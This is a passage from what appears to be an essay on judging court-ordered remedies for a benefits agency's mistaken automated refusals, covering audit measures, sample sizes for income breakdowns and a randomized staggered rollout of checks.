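Suppose the judge had instead ordered the agency to check every refusal against up-to-date records before sending it, and that these checks catch 60 per cent of mistakes. The agency falls behind and checks only half of its refusals. It has disobeyed the order, but it corrects 150 mistakes a month, five times as many as the first agency, and 90 of them affect the poorest claimants. A court that looked only at compliance would fine this agency and praise the first, despite the first agency's worse results.

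Each measure needs some care in the collecting.

- **Systems disclosed.** An auditor should work out the total from the agency's contracts and invoices.
- **Time to answer.** An average hides the people who wait longest, so the auditor should report the slowest tenth as well. She should also read some of the answers, because a standard letter is very quick to send.
- **Errors corrected.** The agency's own count of reversed refusals means little without an independent audit.
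- **Reversals by income group.** A benefits agency already knows its claimants' incomes. A firm that sells hiring software doesn't, and might have to use postcodes, which are cruder.

The income breakdown needs a bigger sample than the error rate does. A quarterly audit of 600 refusals finds 30 or so mistakes, too few to divide between income groups. Over a year the auditor would find about 120, with about 72 among the poorest claimants. Their share of the mistakes would then be 60 per cent, give or take nine points, which is precise enough to show that their 20 per cent share of the corrections is far too small.

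The judge also needs something to compare the results with. If errors fall after the order, the cause may be better software that the agency was going to buy anyway. American researchers could compare states with and without a ruling, but a national agency has no such comparison group. The judge could create one by having the agency introduce the new checks in a third of its offices at a time, chosen at random. Every office would have the checks within a few months, and an agency that says it can't do everything at once would find it hard to object to this schedule.
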